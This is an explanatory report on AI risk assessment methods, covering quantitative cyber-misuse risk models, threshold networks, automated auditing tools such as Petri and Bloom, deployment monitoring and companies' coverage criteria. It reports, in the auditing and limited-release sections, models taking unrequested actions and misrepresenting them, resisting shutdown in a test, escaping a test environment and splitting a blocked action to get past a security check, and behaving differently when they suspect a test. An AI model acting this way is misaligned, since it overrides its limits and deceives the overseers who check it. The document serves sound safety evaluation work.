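In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues set out six steps for estimating the yearly harm from a danger. They work at SaferAI, the non-profit that graded companies' frameworks.

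1. *Choose scenarios.* The researchers list types of attacker, target and method. In cybersecurity, this gives about 560 combinations, so they drop the implausible ones and keep a small set that represents the rest.
2. *Build a model of each scenario.* Yearly harm is the number of attackers, times the attempts each makes in a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage from a success. They break the chance of success into steps.
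3. *Estimate the baseline.* This is the risk without AI, taken from crime statistics and case studies and checked by an expert.
4. *Choose indicators.* These are measurable facts about an AI system that bear on the model's inputs. The researchers use benchmarks, which are cheap to run on each new system.
5. *Estimate how AI changes each input.* Experts judge what a given benchmark result would mean for real attacks.
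6. *Combine the estimates.* A computer simulation turns the experts' ranges into a range for the total.

A companion paper applies the method to cybercrime. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, give this baseline for one type of criminal group that holds small businesses' data to ransom:

10 groups × 200 attacks a year × 6.4% success × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

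As a plausibility check, scaling up the ransom payments to the whole criminal industry gives about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million that the analytics firm Chainalysis reported for 2024. Some of the inputs are much less certain than this match suggests. For instance, one published figure for the average ransom payment was about $550,000, and another was $3.9 million.

The researchers also tested whether their expert reviewers were paying attention. They gave one reviewer a list of 12 probabilities and secretly falsified three of them, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer, in a field with plenty of data.

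#### Turning benchmark scores into inputs

A benchmark score measures what a model can do in a test, so it can inform a risk estimate but cannot replace one. No formula converts a score on hacking puzzles into a number of crimes. Murray and colleagues use expert judgement to estimate risk from benchmark scores.

The researchers pick about five tasks from a benchmark, ordered by difficulty. For each task, they ask experts to imagine that criminals have an AI system that reliably solves it and everything easier, but usually fails at anything harder. The experts estimate how many groups would attack, how often they would succeed, and how much damage they would do. The answers form a table that links benchmark results to each of these quantities. When a new AI system comes out, the researchers can run the benchmark and look up the corresponding risk without interviewing the experts again.

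The experts follow a version of the Delphi technique called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), with a group discussion between two rounds of estimates. Each estimate consists of a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies in the range. Thinking about the extremes is meant to reduce overconfidence.

This takes a lot of work. The ransomware model had ten inputs and five tasks for each benchmark, so every expert had to make 50 of these four-part estimates, twice. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part covered only the ransomware scenario. For the other scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

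Some of the links between benchmarks and inputs are weak. The researchers used a set of hacking puzzles to estimate how AI would affect the size of ransom payments, because some puzzles involve cryptography and stronger encryption might help criminals negotiate. They acknowledge that ransom size probably has little to do with either of their benchmarks.

#### Running the simulation

A *Monte Carlo simulation* combines the estimates. The computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each input from the ranges that expert gave, and multiplies the values together. It repeats this many thousands of times. Taking all the values in a draw from the same expert preserves some of the correlation between them, because it keeps a pessimist's figures together.

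The shape of a range affects the result. For quantities such as the number of attackers, Murray and colleagues use a distribution with this average:

average = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6

If an expert's best guess is 10 groups and the distribution runs from 5 to 45, the average is (5 + 4 × 10 + 45) ÷ 6 = 15. The small chance of a very high number raises the average well above the best guess.

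### What the cyber models found

Murray and colleagues built nine models, covering attackers from amateurs to the most capable states. They estimated the damage with the best AI available in October 2025 and with an imagined system that could solve every task in both benchmarks. The 2025 AI increased the expected damage in seven of the nine models, most of all in a phishing scenario. The imagined system increased it further. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so the higher estimates are probably more relevant today.

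No single input explained the increases. In some scenarios AI mainly attracted more attackers, and in others it mainly made attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging. It did not consistently help beginners more than experts. A developer that watched only for beginners gaining new skills could miss much of the increase.

The uncertainty was large compared with the changes. In the ransomware model, which started from 10 groups, these were the simulated experts' estimates of the number of groups:

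| AI available to attackers | Most likely number | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Best of October 2025 | 12 | 4 to 58 |
| Solves every benchmark task | 18 | 5 to 64 |

The two ranges overlap almost entirely. An analyst who saw 18 groups next year could not tell from this which row was correct.

In two models, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But part of the reduction came from how they expressed uncertainty, so these two models don't show that AI hinders spies. The experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. In the earlier example, changing the range from 5–45 to 8–12 lowers the average from 15 to 10, even though the best guess is still 10.

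#### How far the experts agreed

Human and simulated experts could be compared only on the ransomware model. Their probabilities were close, differing by 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply when the estimates are combined, so if one group's figures for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage are each half the other group's, its total is an eighth as large. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

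The human experts' estimates also had problems. Someone whose estimate is far from everyone else's should usually be less certain of it, so the researchers checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their estimates were outliers. The correlation varied from 0.08 (almost none) for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert gave a value for criminals with AI that was only a third of the baseline without it, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every task, however hard.

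Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They published them so that other experts could say which ones were wrong.

### A network for setting thresholds

A company's safety framework might say that a model crosses a threshold if it gives attackers "meaningful" help. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) criticises such wording because two assessors could read it differently, and criticises yes-or-no cut-offs because they treat a model just below the line as safe. A few companies have tried to be more precise. Magic set its threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks. An early version of OpenAI's framework used a doubling of attackers' productivity, but OpenAI later removed that criterion.

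Jackson and colleagues propose using a *Bayesian network*, a diagram whose arrows connect items that influence one another. Each item has a table of probabilities that depend on the items pointing to it. When there is new evidence about one item, a program updates the probabilities of the others.

Here is a very small network with invented numbers. Assessors think there is a 20% chance that AI has tipped the balance in favour of online fraudsters. If it has, they expect an 80% chance of a sharp rise in successful frauds this year. If it hasn't, there is still a 30% chance of a rise for other reasons. Then frauds do rise sharply. Out of 100 such situations, AI would have tipped the balance in 20, and 16 of those would see a rise. It would not have done so in the other 80, and 24 of those would see a rise. The new probability is therefore:

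16 ÷ (16 + 24) = 40%

If the company had promised to add safeguards once the probability passed 30%, it would now have to add them. The network cannot show whether 30% is the right threshold. Jackson and colleagues treat that as a question for society, because most of the people exposed to the risk do not create it.

Jackson and colleagues illustrate the approach with phishing, where the available evidence makes the tables hard to fill in. An industry group counted about 275,000 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025. AI might explain much of this fourfold rise or very little. Security companies' reports can also exaggerate a threat that their products address. Jackson and colleagues want to make the sample threshold measurable, but it still includes the phrase "a rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape", so they concede that it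 shares some of the faults they criticise.

#### How the two approaches differ

The SaferAI models estimate how much damage a type of attack will do in a year and which steps AI makes easier. The threshold network estimates the probability that overall conditions have become intolerable, and can include defenders' actions. SaferAI also draws its models as Bayesian networks, but it simplified them to calculate one total, so they cannot be used to work out, for example, how success at one step should change the estimate for another.

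A fuller network can do this, but it requires many more estimates. An item with three yes-or-no influences needs a table with 8 rows, and one with ten needs 1,024. Analysts have to estimate every row or find a shortcut. Standard Bayesian networks also do not allow arrows to form a loop, so they struggle to represent an arms race in which attackers and defenders respond to each other.

### Why the totals are hard to trust

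In 2026, Jackson and colleagues wrote up a workshop of 22 experts on the problems with this kind of modelling. The criticisms they report carry some weight because the people who led the papers on both approaches and on PRA for AI helped to write the report, and were describing weaknesses in their own methods.

#### The scenarios are incomplete

Nine cyber models cannot cover all cybercrime, so the sum of their estimates leaves out the risk from other scenarios. Workshop participants suggested that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on risk. The selection also favours kinds of attack that have happened before, so it could miss new kinds that AI might enable.

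However, the sum of an incomplete set of scenarios is a lower bound only if the individual estimates are not too high, and some may be. The SaferAI models assume that attackers have full access to the AI system without safeguards, and they leave out defenders' use of AI to improve their own methods. Murray and colleagues defend both choices, arguing that determined attackers can still get around safeguards and are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. If either assumption is wrong, the totals could be too high even with many scenarios missing.

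An error in testing could push every estimate the other way. If testers fail to draw out a system's full ability, or the system underperforms on purpose, all nine models receive a score that is too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this uncertainty would outweigh every other input if they included it.

#### There is no catastrophe to check against

Nobody can check a model of AI catastrophes against past cases, as an insurer can check a flood model against decades of flood records, because no AI catastrophe has happened. Waiting for more data would not help much. By the rule of three, it would take 300 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance is below 1%, and the AI systems would have to stay the same throughout.

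Researchers can still check parts of a risk model. For example, modellers could publish a prediction of how much an AI system helps novices with one step, and a human uplift study could then measure it. Data on real attacks could test other predictions. One of SaferAI's models predicts that once AI systems can solve all of one benchmark, a common type of ransomware attack will rise substantially, enough for security companies to notice. If AI systems reach that point and no rise appears, that would count against the model. A rise would be weaker evidence for it, because criminals' methods, defences and AI systems are all changing at once.

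These checks work best for frequent crimes. A model could predict ordinary ransomware accurately and still be badly wrong about an attack that cripples a country's hospitals. Average losses also don't show whether the harm is frequent or rare. An expected loss of $100 million a year could mean $100 million every year or $10 billion once a century, and a government would prepare for these very differently. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme losses separately because experts find it hard to account for them when estimating an average.

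#### More detail can make the answer worse

Breaking a scenario into smaller steps makes each one easier to think about, but it can also leave things out. An expert who is asked how often a skilled group gets into a company's network can draw on experience of every way in, while a risk model that includes only three ways leaves out any others.

Each input added to a model may also be linked to all the others. Five inputs form 10 pairs and ten form 45, and there is little data on how the inputs in any pair are related. Participants at the workshop doubted that the available evidence justifies very detailed models, which may give a false sense of accuracy. Several rough models built in different ways might be more useful, as in weather forecasting. If their results differ, comparing them at least shows which assumptions matter.

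#### AI systems are judging AI systems

Simulated experts are fast and cheap, and few people understand both AI and, say, the practicalities of biological weapons. But using an AI system to estimate the danger of AI systems is circular. If a model's training data understates what AI can do, its estimates will too. A more capable model might even detect what the estimates are for and bias them.

SaferAI found that its simulated experts' estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points depending on which of two benchmarks it used to describe the same AI system. This shows that the simulated experts are consistent, but they could be consistently wrong. The best available comparison is with human experts, who disagree among themselves and have no record of correct answers on these questions either.

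### Which uses survive the objection?

These estimates could be worse than useless. A figure such as "$102 million a year" looks like a measurement, and people will repeat it without its range. It is also easy to manipulate. If a developer multiplies ten estimated inputs and sets each one 20% below its most reasonable value, no single choice looks dishonest, but the result is 0.8^10, or about 11%, of what it should be.

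The reply is that a developer who releases a model has already judged the risk to be low enough, even if nobody wrote down a number. Publishing the inputs at least lets outsiders challenge that judgement. In the example above, a reviewer could notice that every choice shifted the total in the same direction, but only if the developer published the ten inputs along with the total.

The most defensible use of these estimates is therefore to find out where people disagree, which does not require the total to be right. Two experts whose estimates of yearly damage differ tenfold may find that they disagree only about the number of attackers, and can then look for evidence on that number.

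Ranking safeguards within a scenario is also fairly reliable. Suppose one model estimates the yearly damage at $10 million and another at $1 billion. In both models, a safeguard that halves the chance of a successful attack halves the damage, and one that prevents a fifth of attempts cuts the damage by a fifth. The first safeguard ranks higher in both because the disputed inputs cancel out. The ranking could still be wrong if the modellers have misjudged what the safeguards do, or if both models leave out the same way around them.

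The absolute figure does matter when deciding whether a safeguard is worth its cost. If the better safeguard costs $20 million a year, it saves $5 million in one model and $500 million in the other. Comparisons between scenarios have the same weakness. When two groups of experts can differ tenfold on a single scenario, an estimate that ransomware does three times as much damage as attacks on infrastructure is not a good reason to move staff from infrastructure to ransomware.

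Models can also help evaluators decide what to test next by showing which uncertain input most affects the total. This does not always produce a clear answer. In the nine cyber models, the four main inputs contributed about equally to the uncertainty.

Deciding whether a system is acceptable is the most demanding use of risk estimates. If a sound estimate of a few scenarios exceeds a regulator's limit, the regulator has a reason to intervene, because including more scenarios can only raise the total. An estimate below the limit is inconclusive, since the missing scenarios could push the total over it. Showing that a system is safe enough would require an upper bound on the total risk, which none of these methods provides.

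Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five address their worst accidents by combining probability estimates with fixed requirements that a system must meet regardless of the odds. They think it is hard to guarantee that today's AI models meet such requirements, because nobody can inspect a model's inner workings well enough to prove what it will do. Guarantees are easier to give for the equipment around a model. For example, a developer could forbid any hacking test from starting until someone has tried and failed to reach the internet from the test machine, and could follow that rule without estimating the chance of a breakout.

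## How can assessors find risks that nobody has listed?

A risk estimate covers only the scenarios that somebody has written down, and the methods described so far find scenarios by working through a diagram, a list of parts or a taxonomy. Assessors can also search without such a guide, by letting testers explore a model freely, having one model probe another, studying what goes wrong in real use, or writing stories about disasters that have not happened. Some of these searches have found misbehaviour that developers' existing tests missed. Such searches work much better for fairly common behaviour in systems like those already in use than for rare disasters or new kinds of product.

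### Red teaming without a list

In *open-ended red teaming*, testers look for problems without limiting themselves to risks already named. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers do this themselves, also bring in outsiders, and promise not to suppress what the outsiders find.

For example, the developer of a model that can read very long documents might assume that the model could help with a biological weapon only through what it learned in training, and so test only that knowledge. A red team might notice that the model can also learn from papers a user gives it. The developer would then have to revise its risk model, which listed the danger but not this route to it.

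Free exploration produces many odd results, most of which don't matter. Campos and colleagues suggest sorting them in stages, with a quick look at everything and a full risk analysis only for findings that turn out to be serious. They also want the exploration to be systematic, which is hard to arrange because many testers working without instructions may all try the same few tricks.

### One model probing another

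Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates much of this work with three models. The *auditor* runs the test, the *target* is the model under test, and the *judge* scores the result. An audit goes like this:

1. A researcher writes a *seed*, a short instruction in ordinary language. For the electricity company's agent, it might be: "Put the target in charge of a repair schedule. Have a manager press it to cut overtime, and see whether it mentions the repairs it is putting off."
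2. The auditor invents the company, the manager and the maintenance records. It plays the manager and makes up the result whenever the target uses a tool.
3. The auditor adapts to what the target does. It can also rewind the conversation and try a different approach.
4. The judge scores the transcript for qualities such as deception and flattery, and people read the most worrying ones.

Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds. Some models, acting as agents in fictional organisations, tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders without anyone asking them to. Anthropic already knew that its models might do this, but Petri made it easy to change one detail at a time and see how it affected the behaviour. Models were more likely to report when their instructions gave them a lot of autonomy and when the organisation's leaders were involved. Some also tried to report acts that the scenario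 described as harmless, such as putting sugar in candy, which few people would have thought to test for. Anthropic suggests that these models were partly following a familiar story pattern.

#### What limits the search

A person usually chooses the situation in which the auditor improvises. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181, and describes how its researchers get ideas from real incidents, other people's research and conversations with colleagues. If none of the researchers thinks of an agent that manages repairs, Petri probably won't test one. The scores also depend on how many seeds could bring out a given behaviour, so they are useful for comparing models but do not show how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

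An auditor can still find behaviours its seed did not mention. In the January 2026 results, Grok 4 repeatedly took actions nobody had requested and then misrepresented them when questioned. A test for only one of these behaviours could have missed the combination.

Realism is a harder problem, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Petri 2.0 has a filter that makes the auditor rewrite anything implausible, and Anthropic also rewrote many of the seeds. Together, these changes led to a median drop of 47% in how often Claude models showed that they suspected a test. But some models then took less initiative, apparently because the researchers had hidden the temptations so well among routine material that the models overlooked them. A low score could therefore mean that a model either resisted the temptation or never noticed it.

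Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured realism by showing a judge model two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asking which was the audit. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would be wrong half the time. With ordinary Petri audits of cheating on programming tasks, the judge was wrong only 4.6% of the time. When the auditor could use real instructions, tools and code, the judge was wrong 32.8% of the time. The target model cheated about as often in both kinds of audit, so at least in this case the artificial setting had not hidden much cheating.

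Real materials helped much less in a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown. At first, the scenario almost never fooled the judge. Rewriting it raised the rate to 15%, and adding real materials raised it only to 19%. When real conversations involved harmful requests, the judge also tended to mistake them for tests. Dramatic situations are rare in ordinary use, so they look suspicious however carefully someone builds them. Automated audits are therefore likely to be more convincing when they test for everyday misbehaviour than when they test for the dangers that worry people most.

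#### From finding a behaviour to measuring it

Once researchers have found a behaviour, they need to know how common it is. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a companion tool for measuring this. A researcher describes one behaviour, and the tool defines what counts as an example, generates many situations that might provoke it, runs them, and scores the target from 1 to 10 in each. With a few days' work, the researchers used it to measure four behaviours, including sabotage and going along with a user's delusions, in 16 models.

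Bloom was tested on whether it could distinguish ordinary models from versions instructed to show one of ten peculiar behaviours. It could do so for nine of them. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model turned out to show just as much. The best judge model also ranked 40 transcripts much as people did, with a correlation of 0.86. These are good results for measurement, but Bloom was given the behaviour to look for each time, so they are not evidence that it can find an unknown one.

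The choice of auditor can greatly affect the results. One of the peculiar models became increasingly peppy during a conversation. With most auditors, it scored about six points higher than the ordinary model, but with GPT-5 it scored only one point higher. A developer that used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the two models barely differed.

#### Newer tools

Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation tools, in May 2026 (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 2026). Petri's third version, released at the same time, incorporates Bloom. It also has an add-on called Dish, which runs the target model inside the same software that real customers use. Meridian Labs says the target then gets exactly the instructions and tools it would get in production. According to Anthropic, Petri is now a major part of how the UK's AI Security Institute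 tests whether models would sabotage AI research.

Another new method, abstractive red-teaming, searches for categories of question that reliably make a model act out of character. This could reduce the dependence on seeds, because the program looks for the situations as well as the behaviour. Anthropic published it in March 2026, along with AuditBench, a set of 56 models in which researchers had planted hidden behaviours. AuditBench gives auditors known answers to check against, which most comparisons of hazard methods in other industries have lacked. But researchers had to think of these behaviours before planting them, so a tool that finds them all could still miss behaviours that nobody has thought of.

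### Learning from real use

People use AI in more ways than any group of testers could think of, so their conversations are an obvious place to look for new problems. But there are too many conversations to read, and users would not want people reading them. Clio, a system that Anthropic described in 2024, uses a model to summarise each conversation without identifying details. It then groups similar summaries and shows analysts descriptions of the groups instead of the conversations. An unexpected group, such as people asking a chatbot to decide whether they should stop taking their medication, could prompt a new test. To protect privacy, the system hides very small groups, so assessors could miss a new danger that may first appear in only two or three conversations.

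Analysing old conversations reveals new uses but not how the next model will behave. Williams and colleagues therefore had a new model answer real messages from conversations with an older one, the method that would have caught calculator hacking before release. After removing identifying information, they used about 1.3 million conversations from people who had let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and products that other companies had built on OpenAI's models. An electricity company's repair agent would most likely be in that last group, so this search would not have found its problems.

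Outsiders can try the same method without a company's data. WildChat is a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to publication in return for free access. When Williams and colleagues used 100,000 of these conversations, their forecasts of how often misbehaviour would occur were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts are accurate enough to be useful to an outside auditor, at least for chatbots.

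Agents are harder to study this way because they act on things outside the conversation. A new model replaying an old task on live systems could delete real files. To avoid this, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools, using the original session, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only access to network services. They tried this on OpenAI employees' coding sessions. A judge model mistook the imitation for the real session 12% of the time without these resources and almost 50% of the time with all of them, about the same as guessing.

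#### A behaviour found in limited use

In 2026, OpenAI found new problems by giving a small number of its staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. This was the same model that escaped a test environment and posted to GitHub. Earlier models usually gave up when they hit a security restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), its existing pre-deployment tests had missed these failures. In one case, the model got past a security check by splitting up something the check would have blocked whole. A monitor that checked each step separately could have approved all of them.

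OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had seen. It also added a monitor that follows the model's whole sequence of actions and can stop the model. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. This is OpenAI's own account of a small number of cases, but it is a clear example of a search without a list finding something the listed tests had missed.

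#### Reports of incidents

Most organisations that use AI can't search a developer's conversations, but they can learn from each other's accidents. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor rely largely on news reports. Assessors can read them and ask whether something similar could happen with their own system. A hospital that had never considered the risk of staff losing their skills might read about it happening to dispatchers and recognise the same problem in its own pharmacy.

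These databases are better for finding kinds of failure than for estimating how often each one happens. An embarrassing chatbot may get fifty articles, while a company may say nothing about a serious breach, as Google did until a newspaper asked. Slow harms are also likely to be missing because they don't happen on a particular day.

### Writing disasters in advance

Some dangers have never happened, so they are not in any conversation or database. People also tend to treat the worst event they remember as the worst that could occur, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem. To counter this, *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group write detailed stories about AI catastrophes and another estimate how likely and how costly they would be.

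The idea comes from terrorism insurance in the United States. A government programme sends insurers a description of a hypothetical attack, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive material from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and asks them to estimate their losses. The description includes the time, the wind direction and the affected districts.

The version for AI has six steps:

1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit or part of a government, writes a story about a catastrophe. It describes who does what, in what order and in what circumstances.
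2. Underwriters, who estimate risks for a living, judge the probability of the event and the losses it would cause.
3. Meanwhile, they follow real events and update their estimates.
4. The agency combines the results into a new estimate for that type of risk.
5. It publishes the story and the estimate.
6. It writes another story, and the process starts again.

Carpenter and colleagues want the stories to include decisions that could have prevented the disaster. In the story about the power companies whose agents all choose the same weekend in April, one such decision would be whether the grid operator approves the work.

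Imagined events can make up a large share of expected losses. Suppose AI agents have so far caused power cuts that cost an average of $2 million a year, and underwriters estimate that the April scenario has a one-in-5,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $10 billion. The scenario adds $10 billion ÷ 5,000 = $2 million to the expected annual loss, so an insurer that looked only at past losses would underestimate the total by half.

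Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the writers and the underwriters independent of each other, which makes sense because someone who has spent a month on a story may find it too convincing. They also argue that detail can reduce exaggerated fears. "AI destroys the power grid" is hard to dispute, but a story in which six people each have to overlook the same warning is easier to dismiss.

But detail also makes the estimate harder to use. The chance that terrorists will attack that exact corner in Atlanta on that morning is practically zero. An insurer needs the chance of any similar attack, but can't tell from the story which attacks count as similar. If a second story describes an attack two streets away, adding the two estimates may count much of the same risk twice.

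Nobody appears to have published a trial of the full procedure on AI. Carpenter and colleagues support it with a mathematical model that assumes people never forget a recorded story and each story contains everything the underwriters need. The terrorism exercise is real, but it mainly requires estimates of losses, so it provides little evidence that underwriters can estimate the probability of something that has never happened. The AI version might still be worth trying for its stories alone, because an assessor could turn a good one into a test or a drill without believing the number attached to it.

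### When may a search stop?

A search for unknown risks has no clear stopping point, but the failures found so far can suggest how many are left. Testers who keep seeing the same problems have probably found most of the common ones, but if almost every failure is new, most are still to be found.

The *Good-Turing estimate* makes this precise. Alan Turing devised it while breaking codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose testers have observed 200 failures and sorted them into 40 kinds, 12 of which they have seen only once. The estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is:

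kinds seen once ÷ total failures = 12 ÷ 200 = 6%

If a randomly chosen failure from the 200 had arrived last, it would have been of a new kind only if none of the other 199 was of the same kind. This is true of 12 of the 200, or 6%, so about three of the next 50 failures should not fit any of the 40 kinds.

With only 12 such kinds, the estimate is rough, and the true figure could easily be 3% or 10%. The estimate also depends on how finely the testers sort their failures. If they count every wrong address as a separate kind, they will have many kinds with one example each, and their testing will look far from complete. The 6% is also a share of failures and doesn't measure harm, so the missing kinds could all be trivial or could include a catastrophic one.

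#### When the estimate does not apply

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that future failures will come from the same distribution as past ones. This requires the same kinds of people to use the same system for the same sorts of task, and testers to look for failures in the same way. A new model breaks this condition. Calculator hacking appeared with GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have perfectly sorted every failure of the previous model and still had no warning of it. Giving a chatbot access to email also breaks the condition, because it makes new kinds of failure possible.

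Running old conversations through the new model solves part of this problem, because the failures then come from the new model. It doesn't help if people start using the model for something new. The estimate is therefore more reliable for a stable product than just before a major release, when a developer most needs to know whether it has searched enough.

Imagined scenarios do not meet the condition either, because they are not a random sample. A team that keeps thinking of the same ten disasters may have run out of ideas without having found all the risks.

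#### A limit set in advance

Before their audit of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues decided how common a new kind of misbehaviour would have to be for them to find it. They assumed that they would notice anything that appeared at least ten times in a sample of about 700,000 replies. A behaviour that occurs once in 35,000 replies should appear about 20 times, with about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were ten such behaviours, the chance of missing one or more would be at most 5%.

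The audit found nothing new, so new kinds of misbehaviour probably occurred in fewer than one in 35,000 replies. Reporting this limit is a good way to end a search because it shows what the search could have missed. However, the limit depends heavily on the assumption about the audit, and the main evidence for that assumption is calculator hacking. The limit is also fairly high for a popular product. If a model gives ten million replies a day, a behaviour that occurs once in 35,000 replies will occur nearly 300 times a day.

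### Does learning from use come too late?

The drawback of learning from use is that something has to go wrong first. A company can withdraw a chatbot that flatters people, but some harms, such as an epidemic, can't be reversed. Even minor incidents can be hard to undo. When OpenAI's long-running model posted its work to GitHub, the company quickly closed the post, but other people had already copied the method.

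The usual reply is that severe accidents often begin in the same way as minor ones. In September 1977, eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had the same make of reactor, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and someone noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes, so there was no serious damage. An engineer at the manufacturer saw how much worse it could have been and urged the company to warn its customers. The warning had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island when they made the same mistake.

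Davis-Besse supports the reply, because a harmless incident there had revealed most of the pathway to a disaster. But it shows that finding a pathway is of little use unless somebody acts on it.

Some dangers may give no such warning. A person planning a biological attack has every reason to make each question look like ordinary study, and if they run a downloaded model on their own computer, the developer will never see the questions. A model that behaved well until it had a chance to do serious harm would not cause minor incidents beforehand either. For these dangers, developers have to rely on imagination and on tests before release.

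Releasing a model to a few people first is a sensible compromise for many other risks, as OpenAI's experience with its long-running model suggests. How much this helps depends on how the harm grows. A small release limits the damage from flattery, which increases with the number of users, but it may not prevent an epidemic, which a single user could start.

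## How do assessors decide which risks deserve coverage?

Assessors who search thoroughly find far more risks than they can test. Developers mostly keep the ones that could kill a great many people and that they know how to measure. The resulting list is short enough for a company to act on, but it leaves out some severe dangers. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends largely on how concentrated the harm is and whether a test result would change anyone's decision.

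### What the companies cover

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) all set thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for automated AI research, but they differ on almost everything else.

| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
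| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under research | None | Threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Threshold | None | Threshold |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Models working against their developers | Under research | Threshold | Lower-level threshold |
| Large-scale manipulation | Left out | None | Threshold |

Google DeepMind looks for the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets each threshold at the smallest set of capabilities needed for one of them. In April 2026 it added lower thresholds for harms that are significant but not severe. It chose its domains because early research suggested that serious risks were most likely to arise there, and it says it keeps looking for others.

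Anthropic reserves the word "catastrophic" for harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Its policy requires its regular risk reports to state the criteria it used to choose which dangers to assess. Cyberattacks are not among the core dangers. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in a post titled *Anthropic Risk Report*, called this odd but accepted that one could argue cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own. Anthropic does include them in the rules it has proposed for governments to impose on developers. It also tests its own models' hacking skills, so a company's policy is an imperfect guide to what it tests.

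Meta's February 2025 framework works backwards from outcomes that are plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI says Meta's framework partly informed its own criteria, which add measurability.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models for dangers including cyberattack skills and a willingness to sabotage AI research. Few bodies say what they leave out as plainly as the government did in February 2025, when it changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

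### OpenAI's five conditions

OpenAI tracks a danger, which means testing for it before every major release, only if the danger meets all five of these conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | What it can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Somebody can identify a causal path to severe harm | Dangers that nobody has traced yet |
| Measurable | Capability tests closely track the potential for harm | Dangers that depend on a model's habits or its surroundings |
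| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | A power cut that kills sixty people |
| Net new | Without frontier AI, the harm was impossible at that scale, for that attacker or at that cost with the tools of, say, 2021 | Fraud that criminals could already commit just as cheaply |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly put it right | Slow damage that people can still repair |

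OpenAI sets a high bar for severity so that the worst dangers get the most attention. An accident that killed 900 people would fall below this bar, though it would count as a catastrophe under California's law. OpenAI's other safety work covers many smaller harms, but those do not trigger this policy's thresholds.

The "net new" condition stops assessors from blaming AI for harm that would have happened anyway. A familiar crime can still qualify if AI lets a different kind of criminal commit it or makes it much cheaper to commit.

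The last condition is reasonable for damage that people notice in time to fix. For example, a company that found its dispatchers could no longer plan repairs by hand could retrain them. But harm that builds slowly may be hard to reverse by the time anyone notices it, and assessors have to judge beforehand whether a remedy will be feasible.

OpenAI used to track persuasion but dropped it in this version, explaining that it did not fit the criteria and that many of the remedies lie with society as a whole. Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation, which is much the same danger. Whether a risk is covered therefore depends partly on each company's criteria.

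#### What measurability leaves out

Measurability is the hardest condition to judge. The argument for requiring it is that a threshold nobody can measure doesn't commit a company to anything. If OpenAI promised to stop when a model became "too persuasive", it could release the model while its staff were still arguing about what the phrase meant.

However, whether a danger can be measured depends on the state of testing as well as on the danger. For example, OpenAI moved nuclear weapons from its tracked list to a research list because much of the information it needs to fully study the risk is classified. It also points out that a bomb-maker needs fissile material and special equipment, which is a reason to think the risk is lower, whereas the secrecy only makes the risk harder to estimate.

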